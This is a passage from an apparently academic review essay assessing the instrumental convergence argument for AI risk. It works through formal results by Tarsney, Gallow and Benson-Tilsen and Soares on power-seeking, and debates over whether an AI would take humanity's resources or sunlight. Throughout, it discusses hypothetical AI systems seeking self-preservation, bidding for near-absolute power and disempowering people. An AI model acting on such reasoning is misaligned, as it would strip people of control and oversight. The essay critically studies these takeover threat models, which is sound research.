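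A "random agent" has a utility function of this kind, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Suppose it must choose between two positions, and some relation, such as "gives more power than", ranks one above the other. The relation is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that position with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

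### Everything the agent had before, and more

Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and defines "wide range" in four ways. Under the simplest definition, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. This relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Extra lotteries can't make the best one worse, so no agent has a reason to prefer the smaller set. Regularity ensures that some agents will prefer one of the additions.

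The resulting bias can be large or tiny. Suppose one position lets an agent pick any of three outcomes and another lets it pick only from the first two. If the agent never values two outcomes equally, the third is its favourite one-third of the time, and it then chooses the larger set. The rest of the time it is indifferent between the positions and tosses a coin, so overall it chooses the larger set two-thirds of the time. With 100 outcomes against 99, it chooses the larger set only 50.5% of the time.

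These majorities include half of the indifferent agents, and any fee would put those agents off the larger set. If the larger set of three came with a small fee, at least two-thirds of random agents would choose the smaller set. We can therefore infer little from strict convergence about what agents would give up to gain power.

*Interiority* is a stricter condition. It requires the stronger position to offer every lottery that the weaker one does, and also every lottery that differs from one of those by a small enough amount in any direction. This relation is absolutely convergent because the stronger position always lets an agent that prefers some outcomes to others improve on the weaker position's best lottery, by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

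For example, suppose the weaker position gives an agent a one-in-three chance of each of three outcomes, and the stronger one lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would raise its expected utility from 1/3 to 3/5. To reach the stronger position, it would accept up to a 44% risk of ending up with an outcome it values at 0. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 would improve only from 2/3 to 4/5, and would accept a risk of up to 17%. Tarsney proves that any such agent will run some risk to reach a position that is stronger in this sense, whereas with mere inclusion some agents will run no risk.

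Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies, in part, that his definitions don't refer to the agent's own ends, and that his results concern what the agent will risk as well as what it would like to have.

The interiority result also doesn't depend on the ignorance premise. Its proof assumes only that the agent is not indifferent to everything, so it applies to each such agent individually, including an AI devoted to human welfare. Someone who expects developers to give AI systems good goals can consistently accept it. Instead of an assumption about the agent's goals, the defender needs to assume that the agent can reach a position where it has gained in every direction and lost nothing.

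### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that several familiar instrumental goals are examples of power in these senses, if we idealise a little.

**Survival.** A destroyed agent can do nothing further, so the only lottery left to it is the one over what happens in its absence. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction, and usually more. This is an idealisation because it assumes that events would unfold the same way whether the agent was idle or destroyed. That could fail if, for example, people would replace a destroyed AI with a better one that had the same goals, but would not replace an idle one. Destruction would then make an outcome possible that survival did not.

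Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent. Suppose one door leads to outcome 1 and another to outcome 2, and an agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever door it opens, it has an even chance of each outcome. If it first learns where the doors lead, it can get either outcome for certain, or still get the original lottery by ignoring what it has learned. Tarsney links this to Good's theorem, which says that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. He extends the point to cognitive improvements that help an agent learn more from its existing evidence. Gallow took a less favourable view of cognitive enhancement because an agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. But an agent that plans to learn where the doors lead before choosing can't foresee which one it will open either, and this doesn't put it at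 a disadvantage.

Gallow also describes a game in which an agent would give up resources to avoid learning something. The agent wants only paperclips, and a predictor that never errs has studied its program. The predictor has given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand back 1, and otherwise nothing. The agent can first give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction. If it finds out, it will have no reason to hand back the 1, so the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. Now suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the choice it would be most pleased to learn it had made. If it stays ignorant, it will hand back the 1, because doing so would be a sign that it had received the 100. It then finishes with 9 paperclips rather than none. Tarsney's decision trees exclude this game because their probabilities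 don't depend on the agent's strategy, but an AI whose program others could inspect might face something like it.

Resources such as money, energy or computing power could increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority if they improved its chances of success whatever its goal. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous, because few resources help with every goal. Acquiring them would also have to leave all the agent's earlier options open. An agent that spends a day earning money, for example, can no longer finish its task that morning.

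Tarsney accepts that most choices involve such trade-offs and that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority. He defends the results as useful approximations, pointing out that Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free. The comparison is reasonable when the losses are small, but it is less useful for a bid for power over humanity, where the size of the losses is one of the main points in dispute.

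### Ignoring which outcomes an agent can reach

An agent that can bring about either of two outcomes seems to have more power than an agent that can bring about only a third. But neither of the first two definitions ranks their positions, since neither position includes the other. Tarsney therefore considers *permuted inclusion*, a definition on which it doesn't matter *which* outcomes an agent can reach. On this definition, one position gives more power than another if, after we swap the labels of some outcomes, its lotteries include all of the other's and more.

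This relation is only weakly convergent. Symmetry guarantees that swapping labels doesn't change how attractive a set of lotteries is to random agents on the whole, and adding lotteries can't make it less attractive. But the additions may not attract anyone new. Tarsney gives this example:

- **Up** leads to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).
- **Down** leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

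If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes the first lottery available from going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives more power. But outcome 3 has a probability of 1/6 in every lottery, so only the agent's preference between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. Agents that prefer outcome 1 go up and agents that prefer outcome 2 go down, and symmetry makes these preferences equally likely. The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

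*Permuted interiority* solves this problem by requiring that the relabelled lotteries fall inside the larger set and not on its boundary. Tarsney proves that it is strictly convergent. For example, suppose one position offers only the lottery (60%, 20%, 20%), while a more flexible one offers (30%, 55%, 15%), (15%, 70%, 15%), (15%, 55%, 30%) and any mixture of them. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the fixed lottery into (20%, 60%, 20%), which is the average of the three flexible ones.

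| Outcomes the agent values at 1 (the rest at 0) | Expected utility of the fixed lottery | Best expected utility in the flexible position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 only | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The flexible position is better for four of these six goals. Agents that favour outcome 1 over outcome 2 prefer the fixed lottery, and an equal number with the opposite preference prefer the flexible position. Agents that value the two outcomes equally make flexibility the majority choice, because they would be indifferent between the fixed lottery and its relabelled copy, and the flexible position always offers them something slightly better than the copy. The proof uses agents close to this point of indifference in the same way. The relation is not absolutely convergent, because an agent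 may care most about something that only the less powerful position offers.

| Notion of power | What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely than not |
| Interiority | The same, with room to spare in every direction | Certain (probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more, after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely as not |
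| Permuted interiority | The same, with room to spare in every direction | More likely than not |

### Why no complete ranking is possible

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure can give every position a score for power and still predict which one a random agent would probably choose.

Suppose an agent can choose between two kinds of influence over three outcomes. A *veto* rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. A *boost* raises the probability of one outcome of the agent's choice to 3/5 and leaves the other two at 1/5 each.

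| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent vetoes the one outcome it dislikes and is certain to be satisfied. The hard-to-please agent dislikes two outcomes and can veto only one, so it would rather have the boost.

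Symmetry only requires that every outcome is equally likely to be the exceptional one, so it doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common. Regularity requires every kind to have some probability, but that probability can be as small as we like. One permissible distribution therefore makes a random agent almost certain to choose the veto, and another makes it almost certain to choose the boost. A complete ranking has to put one above the other or rank them equally, and any of these gives the wrong prediction for some permissible distribution.

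Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a score, which is the agent's highest achievable probability of getting an outcome in a given set, averaged over all sets of outcomes. With three outcomes there are eight such sets, including the empty one and the full one. The veto scores about 69% and the boost 65%. Someone who relied on this measure would expect agents to choose the veto, and would be wrong about every hard-to-please agent in the example.

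More generally, an agent prefers the veto if the outcome it ranks second is more than a third of the way up from its worst outcome to its best. We can predict what a random agent will do if we know how often that is true. For instance, if the utilities of the three outcomes are independent draws from a uniform distribution, an agent will choose the veto two-thirds of the time. Tarsney suggests using this sort of assumption to obtain actual probabilities, but leaves the calculations to future work. The prediction would then rest partly on an assumption about the agent's goals.

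Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", he argues that the case for expecting an AI to seek power needs substantive assumptions about its architecture, its capacity to learn and its training environment. Tarsney's proof supports him for positions that the four relations don't rank. It doesn't support the stronger claim that nothing follows without assumptions about goals, since the results for inclusion and interiority need hardly any such assumptions.

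### Near-absolute power

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an important exception. It includes every lottery that any other position offers, and an agent that has it can choose its favourite outcome, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position.

An agent may still gain nothing from absolute power. The easy-to-please agent with a veto is already certain of a satisfactory outcome, so it wouldn't give up anything or take any risk to become all-powerful. The hard-to-please agent with a boost would raise its expected utility from 3/5 to 1, so it could rationally risk a great deal.

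Tarsney acknowledges that no real agent is likely to achieve absolute power, and that doing so may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. But expected utility changes gradually with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

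Tarsney's results come closest to the catastrophic pursuit claim here, on the further premises that the AI has a good chance of gaining control over nearly everything and that no rival is strong enough to stop it. He contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power there brings large risks and can mean giving up a quiet, private life. He concludes that we may be able to infer relatively little from convergence about how AI systems would behave in such a world.

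Neither premise mentions the AI's goals, so a defender can use both without begging the question. But supporting them requires evidence about how quickly AI abilities will grow, how secure human institutions will be and how many comparable systems will exist. If someone doubts the default claim because they expect gradual progress and many competing AI systems, the premises alone give them no reason to change their mind.

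Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, give one reason to take the premise about rivals seriously. States deter each other because each can seriously damage the others, but people may be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI in this way. They also accept that other AI systems could keep such an AI in check, and are willing to add this to their list of ways humanity might survive.

They suggest strengthening the case for convergence by assuming more about how people will treat AI systems. If people constantly destroyed and replaced them, took what they produced and frustrated most of their goals, a desire for survival or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe. Bad treatment leaves an AI system with less to lose by bidding for power, so a bid becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of success. But people could change how they treat AI systems, whereas they could not change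 a law of rational choice.

### Why the two analyses reach different verdicts

Gallow calls the convergence thesis mostly false, whereas Tarsney finds a "non-trivial grain of truth" in it. Their theorems are compatible, and much of the difference between their conclusions comes from how they describe outcomes.

Gallow mostly works with grand worlds, which specify what the agent did as well as what resulted. An AI that seizes power can then never reach a world in which it didn't. Its lotteries can't include those available to an AI that left things alone, so neither inclusion nor interiority ever ranks one of these choices above the other. Permuted interiority fails as well, because after seizing power the AI can't give any probability to worlds in which it never did. Only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it is only weakly convergent. Tarsney's strongest results require different paths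 to lead to the same outcomes, which is a natural assumption if the agent cares only about outcomes. He leaves open how far his conclusions hold if agents also have preferences about their own actions.

Some tendency towards power remains even in grand worlds. Suppose one act lets an agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2, while another gives it an even chance of outcomes 3 and 4, so that no outcome can follow from both acts. If the agent's desires for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, it prefers the act that offers the choice about 70% of the time. This preference fits both Gallow's bias towards later choices and Tarsney's idea of power as a wider range of lotteries.

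Gallow and Tarsney also differ over what "random" means. Gallow assumes that desires for different worlds are independent and that liking a world is as probable as disliking it by the same amount. The second assumption limits how far hard-to-please agents can outnumber easy-to-please ones, so it excludes some of the distributions used in Tarsney's incompleteness proof. Tarsney's weaker assumptions yield no prediction in the example of the veto and the boost. Under Gallow's, if desires are normally distributed, an agent chooses the veto about 68% of the time.

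But Tarsney's symmetry condition is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the possible outcomes are ten worlds, the first with one million paperclips, the second with two million, and so on up to ten million. We would expect many agents that care about paperclips to want as many as possible or as few as possible. If an agent has ten different utilities to assign to these worlds, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign them, and symmetry makes all of these equally probable. In only two does the agent's utility steadily rise or steadily fall with the number of paperclips. The condition therefore makes simple, recognisable goals extremely rare. This weakens the two permuted notions as guides to real AI systems, but it doesn't affect interiority, which holds for both simple and scrambled goals.

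Finally, Gallow and Tarsney test different claims. Gallow asks whether a random AI will pursue the particular goals on Bostrom's list, and finds decisions in which it probably won't. Tarsney asks what it will do when one position is more powerful than another by an abstract definition. In the version of Russian roulette where the safe option ends the game, none of his four relations ranks playing against staying safe, because playing risks death but may lead to more choices, while staying safe guarantees one outcome. So both philosophers can accept that survival is useful without predicting that an agent will always protect its life. They disagree about how much of the thesis remains once we set such decisions aside, and that depends on how often real AI systems will face them.

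### Would even odds be enough?

Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. This is hard to dispute as a point about precaution, but his theorems don't establish that chance for any real AI. He doesn't argue that the goals of actual systems will be anything like random, and he thinks it unclear whether training will reliably remove unwanted tendencies.

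His definitions also compare only two positions at a time. Suppose an agent has eleven options. Ten lead to one outcome each, and the eleventh lets it choose between two others. If the agent never values two outcomes equally, it will choose the eleventh option over any one of the others two-thirds of the time. When all eleven are available, it will choose the eleventh only 2 times in 12, or about 17% of the time, though this is still twice as often as it will choose any other single option. Tarsney says the most interesting figure would be the probability that an AI seeks power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off, and he leaves that for future work.

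A 50% chance of a power-seeking tendency would not make catastrophe the expected outcome either. The AI would also have to act on the tendency, succeed, and thereby leave humanity permanently worse off. If each of these three steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of existential catastrophe would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%. A risk that high would still justify enormous efforts to prevent it.

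A defender might answer that more superintelligent AIs will follow the first. If ten systems each had an independent even chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one did would be 99.9%. But systems built by similar methods may share the same tendencies, in which case the chance that at least one of the ten seeks power could be little higher than the chance for a single system. If they differ, each may have nine rivals of similar strength, which makes it harder to defend the premise on which near-absolute power was attainable.

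Cappelen and colleagues need less from the argument, because they treat convergence as one consideration among several. They divide the argument into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe would be if both happened. The answers only need to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

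## Whether one agent's power must come at people's expense

An AI's power endangers people only if they lose something when it gains power. The conflict premise is that they do, but the theorems of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney can't support it, because each theorem models a single agent choosing among outcomes, with nobody else who could lose anything.

### Potential threats and usable matter

Bostrom gives two reasons for expecting conflict. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gallow quotes, he writes that an AI calculating pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. People might be threats, he adds, and "they certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky makes the point about resources in his best-known sentence on the subject, which says that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms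 which it can use for something else". In an exchange that Caplan (2016) reproduces, Yudkowsky says that leaving a person alive is an opportunity cost to a paperclip maximiser.

People threaten an AI only while they can stop it or build something else that can. An AI that could easily defeat them would face little threat from them, except perhaps that they might build a rival. It could remove that threat without killing anyone, for instance by taking away their computer chips. If people permanently lost control of their future as a result, that could still be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction.

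The argument about matter is stronger for more capable AIs. A weak AI can't turn a city into paperclips, but as an AI becomes more capable, doing so takes less effort, so a smaller benefit would justify it.

### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument about resources mathematically. It responds to critics who expected a powerful AI to leave people alone, either because the universe has plenty of resources or because the AI would gain more from trade than from conflict.

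The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with a state that can change from one step to the next. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and decides which of its resources to send there. Resources include energy and matter, but also technologies that make new actions possible. An action may use up what the agent sends, return it or return more. Whatever the agent keeps back carries over to the next step. The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

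U = U₁(final state of region 1) + U₂(final state of region 2) + …

The agent knows what every action will do and carries out the best strategy available.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if all the region's possible states have the same utility for it. The agent then has only instrumental reasons to act there. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them, though their formal definition requires every action to return what it uses within a single step.

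They prove three theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare. Then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
- **Theorem 2.** If those new resources also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
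- **Theorem 3.** This remains true if the agent cares about the region, provided that its gain elsewhere exceeds the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

Their example is the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may value those in some regions more than those in others.

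A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose there are two regions of three bits each, and the agent starts with no energy. People live in one region, which is in the state they prefer, 1 0 1. The other region is 0 0 0, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can burn one outside bit for the energy to turn another into a 1, for a total of 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can turn all three outside bits into 1s, for a total of 3. An indifferent agent therefore leaves the people's region in complete disorder.

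The table shows what happens if each 1 in the people's region is worth *w* to the agent.

| Value of *w* | People's region (starts as 1 0 1) | Other region (starts as 0 0 0) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 2 + 2*w* |
| More than 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 1 + 3*w* |

In the last row, the agent cares more about the people's region than about the other one, but it still overwrites the pattern they wanted. Now suppose the agent values the pattern itself, assigning *v* to the exact state 1 0 1 and nothing to any other state of that region. Leaving the people alone is then worth 1 + *v*, while taking their resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere from 1 to 3. The agent therefore leaves them alone if *v* is more than 2, which is the threshold in Theorem 3.

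### What the model takes for granted

Theorem 2 is weaker than it may sound. To "take new resources" from a region, an agent only has to put one solar panel in a desert or trade with the inhabitants at a profit. The agent in the Bit Universe strips the region because it loses nothing by burning a bit and can use each extra unit of energy.

The model also leaves out most of the drawbacks that made the pursuit claim doubtful. Only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter to the agent. Gallow's AI, which has to fetch milk as soon as possible, would not fit the model. (Thorstad describes the agent's utility as accumulating over time, but the original does not define it that way.) The model contains no probabilities, so no plan can fail by bad luck.

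In the model, people can resist by destroying what the agent sends into their region, in which case there may be no "cheap lunch" there. But one region can affect another only through the agent's resources, and whatever the agent keeps back is safe, so the model rules out retaliation against the agent's other possessions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the first agent has a general way of predicting them, and that treating the agent as separate from its environment makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

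Whether people's resources would be worth taking in reality is an empirical question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million joules of chemical energy. They find it implausible that an AI wouldn't bother to take this energy, and point out that better sources elsewhere are no reason to ignore Earth if the AI can use both. This is a good reply to the claim that space has enough resources for everyone. The figures also suggest that an AI seeking energy would have more reason to take the land than the living things on it, since their chemical energy equals only about ten days of sunlight on the same ground.

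### Trade or seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent in their model will trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force would. They accept that this may protect people from a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Some optimists appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky answers that the principle assumes both parties will go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and doesn't show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his other example, that trading peacefully with Native Americans would not necessarily have made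 Europeans richer than taking the land.

Suppose people can pay an AI 3 units a year to let them keep their land, and the AI could produce 50 units a year there itself. If seizing and holding the land costs 10 units a year, the AI gains 40 by taking it, more than the 3 it would be paid, so it takes the land. If people can raise that cost to 48, the AI gains only 2 by taking the land and does better to trade.

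Convergence explains why the AI makes this comparison, but the result depends on what each side can do. In his reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, Betz lists as a separate premise that a superintelligence can take control of any resources on Earth, including people.

### Thorstad's objections to the regional model

Thorstad accepts the theorems but doubts that we learn much from them, because we already knew that an AI with no concern for people would not treat them well. The argument from convergence, however, is supposed to cover agents with a wide variety of goals, including some agents that care about people.

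This objection is serious. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes the work's subject as strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends. But the theorems do not measure how many goals lead to a given strategy. They show what follows if an agent is indifferent to people, or not concerned enough about them. Not knowing an AI's goals does not justify assuming indifference either. An agent with randomly drawn preferences would almost never be exactly indifferent to a region. It would usually have some arbitrary preference about it, like the agent that wants 1 1 1.

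Theorem 3 does cover agents that care about people, and Thorstad distinguishes two claims about them. The first is that a superintelligence will sometimes find it worthwhile to move resources from people to other uses. This is plausible and not alarming, since governments also move resources from one region to another. The second is that it will find it worthwhile to take so much that humanity is permanently disempowered. This would support the catastrophic pursuit claim, but the theorems establish it only for an agent whose gain from using the resources elsewhere outweighs its concern for people.

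Thorstad adds that philosophers have long debated such trade-offs between individuals, nations, generations and species, and have proposed many ways to block the worst of them. An agent could treat some acts as forbidden, give priority to whoever is worst off, or have a utility function with an upper limit. What he calls the "wise fool problem" is that defenders need to explain why a superintelligence clever enough to overcome humanity would make decisions in a way too simple to include any of these.

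He also thinks designers could easily fix the danger in the model. They could give the people's region a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. Or they could have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and ignore any act for which that probability was too low.

The first of these proposals can fail in the Bit Universe, because a large weight on 1s makes the agent fill the people's region with 1s, whatever the people wanted. Designers would have to specify the right thing for the agent to value as well as how much to value it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to be hard because human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's. But as Thorstad points out, their theorems don't support that expectation. It is a premise about values, and someone who expects developers to give AI systems good goals will reject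 it.

More generally, Tarsney cautions that results depending on particular rules for how regions and resources change can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

### Power that several agents can have at once

A good is rivalrous if one person's having it leaves less for others, as with land but not a mathematical proof. Several of Bostrom's convergent goals involve both kinds of good. If an AI discovers a better battery, people can use the design too, but the AI may compete with them for the lithium needed to build it.

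Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. Under this definition, one agent can have power without leaving others with less. He imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested anything else, the others would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Gallow likewise sees no reason to think that power is zero-sum if it means the ability to pursue one's own ends.

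The pizza case depends on deference. An AI that would do whatever people asked could have enormous power while leaving people with enormous power too. But if two of the friends want different pizzas and neither will give way, they can't both have absolute power. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power must be at least partly rivalrous among agents who want different things and won't defer to one another, since one can be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power in those circumstances will to some extent try to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this happens and calls for formal work on the question.

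Power alone therefore doesn't establish the conflict premise, which also requires that the AI's aims differ from people's and that the AI will not defer to them. Defenders can argue that a random goal would almost always meet these conditions, but that argument relies on the ignorance premise again.

The premise is also easier to defend for control than for wealth. Suppose people have 100 units of resources and an AI has 10. The AI's inventions then raise the total to 1,000, of which people receive 200 and the AI receives 800. People are twice as rich as before, but the AI now has four times as much as they do, and they may no longer be able to overrule it.

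### Why states leave their rivals standing

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* objects to the case in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* on the grounds that conflict does not have to end in destruction. States pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We would want to know of a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

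Svarc makes a similar point about convergence. A father needs some power to look after his children, but that doesn't mean more power is always in his interest, no matter how much he already has. Svarc therefore holds that defenders of the convergence argument need something like the catastrophic pursuit claim.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic, but their point about deterrence applies here too, since deterrence restrains states only if they are roughly comparable in power. They add that over the thousands of years they are considering, states too might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

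States have reasons besides fear not to attack each other. Liechtenstein has no army, but Switzerland and Austria leave it alone because they would gain little by invading, other countries would object, and few Swiss or Austrians would want it. A superintelligence without rivals would not have to worry about objections, but it might still see little to gain from attacking or prefer not to. European conquest in the Americas shows how badly a weaker side can fare when the stronger one wants its land. The defender's reply that a large advantage removes the restraints on states is therefore right about deterrence, which depends on capability. To extend the reply to every restraint, the defender must also assume something about what the AI values.

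If several AI systems had similar power, people might survive through bargaining. Cappelen and colleagues sketch a simple model in which some superintelligent systems are aligned, meaning they share human values, and others are not. If half are aligned and a single system takes control, people have an even chance of survival. If many systems instead divide resources by bargaining, the aligned half controls about half of everything, and people survive on that share. Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that the unaligned ones might easily destroy humanity anyway, and that the aligned ones might be less capable and so bargain from a weaker position.

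### How much a slight concern would buy

A very powerful AI might need to care about people only slightly to spare them, because sparing them would take so little of its resources. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He argues that this doesn't make the AI likely to leave one. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

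The comparison is a reason not to expect an indifferent AI to be generous because it is rich. But an AI that cares even slightly about people's survival might still leave the gap. Suppose its utility is the fraction of sunlight it collects, plus *v* if people survive. Leaving the gap lowers its utility by about 0.00000000045, so a *v* of one billionth would be enough for it to leave the gap.

Readers raised this in the discussion below *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the same essay. One suggested a closer analogy, in which Arnault takes over a company that used to earn you $77 a year, and you ask to keep receiving the $77 so that you don't starve. Another defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing caring a little from caring enough. In an economy that was rapidly taking Earth apart, air, food and shelter would be expensive, and an AI might value people's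 survival at less than they cost. Sparing people would then mean giving up sunlight and also the planet's own matter, or at least delaying the use of that matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply differently in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They argue that an AI's concern for people would have to be of exactly the right kind. An AI that liked having people around might want to edit them first, much as people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and think an AI is unlikely to develop such a concern at all.

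These examples show that a concern for people can go wrong in many ways, but we cannot infer how likely those ways are from how many there are. Their likelihood depends on how AI systems acquire their values, and instrumental convergence has no implications for that. The reply therefore relies on an additional premise about final goals.

A slight concern of the right kind might also save people's lives without leaving them in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a tiny part of the universe would be a tragedy even if the people there were happy, and such confinement could count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. An AI might have to give up control over nearly everything else to leave people in control of their future. A *v* of one billionth would be enough for it to leave people the sunlight, but far too small for it to give up that much control.

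## Having goals and maximising expected utility

An AI will compete with people for land, sunlight or control only if it has goals and can work out how to achieve them. The argument from convergence assumes both in its agency premise. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". Thorstad points out that many arguments for the pursuit claim depend on a similar assumption, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

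Defenders support the premise in two ways. The mathematical argument is that others can exploit any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, so capable agents will maximise it. The practical argument is that people will build agents with goals because such agents are useful.

### What kind of agent the argument needs

A system can perform a task very well without having any goal beyond it. A navigation app compares routes, picks the fastest and recalculates if a road is closed. More computing power might help it find better routes, but it chooses only among routes, so it can't choose to get more computing power.

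Describing such a system as having a goal can still be useful. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will capture an undefended queen by supposing that it wants to win, without knowing how it calculates. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. It predicts Stockfish's moves on the board well, but not its behaviour outside the game. Stockfish would win more games with more memory and can't win if a user closes the program, but it doesn't try to get more memory or prevent the closure, because it searches only through legal chess moves.

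The pursuit claim requires a more capable planner, one with a model of the world that includes itself, its resources and the people who could switch it off. It must also consider plans that affect these things and choose among them by how well they serve its goal. The catastrophic pursuit claim also requires a goal that extends far enough in time and space to make enormous power worth having.

The theorems of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney require the system to maximise expected utility exactly, but the informal argument doesn't. Even so, how an agent chooses can greatly affect whether it seeks power. Suppose again that leaving things alone is worth 0.90 to an agent, and that a bid for power is worth 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.20 if it fails. With a 95% chance of success, the bid has an expected utility of about 0.95, so a maximiser would make it. An agent that considers ordinary plans first,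 and accepts the first one worth at least 0.85, would settle on a plan before considering the bid.

### The money pump

Omohundro's traveller, who went in circles between three cities, is an informal example of a money pump. In a more exact example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for any swap that gives it something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units.

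| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it has afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | It prefers C to A | C | 99 |
| Swap C for B | It prefers B to C | B | 98 |
| Swap B for A | It prefers A to B | A | 97 |

The agent now has the option it started with, but is three units poorer. After 33 rounds it would have one unit left. An agent that ranked the three options from best to worst would refuse at least one of the swaps.

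An agent that looks ahead can escape this simple pump. It foresees that if it takes B, it will then take A. It prefers C to A, so it stops after the first swap, having paid one unit for something it likes better. Philosophers have designed other pumps for agents that know every offer in advance.

Avoiding circular preferences is only part of what an expected utility maximiser must do. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms:

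- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
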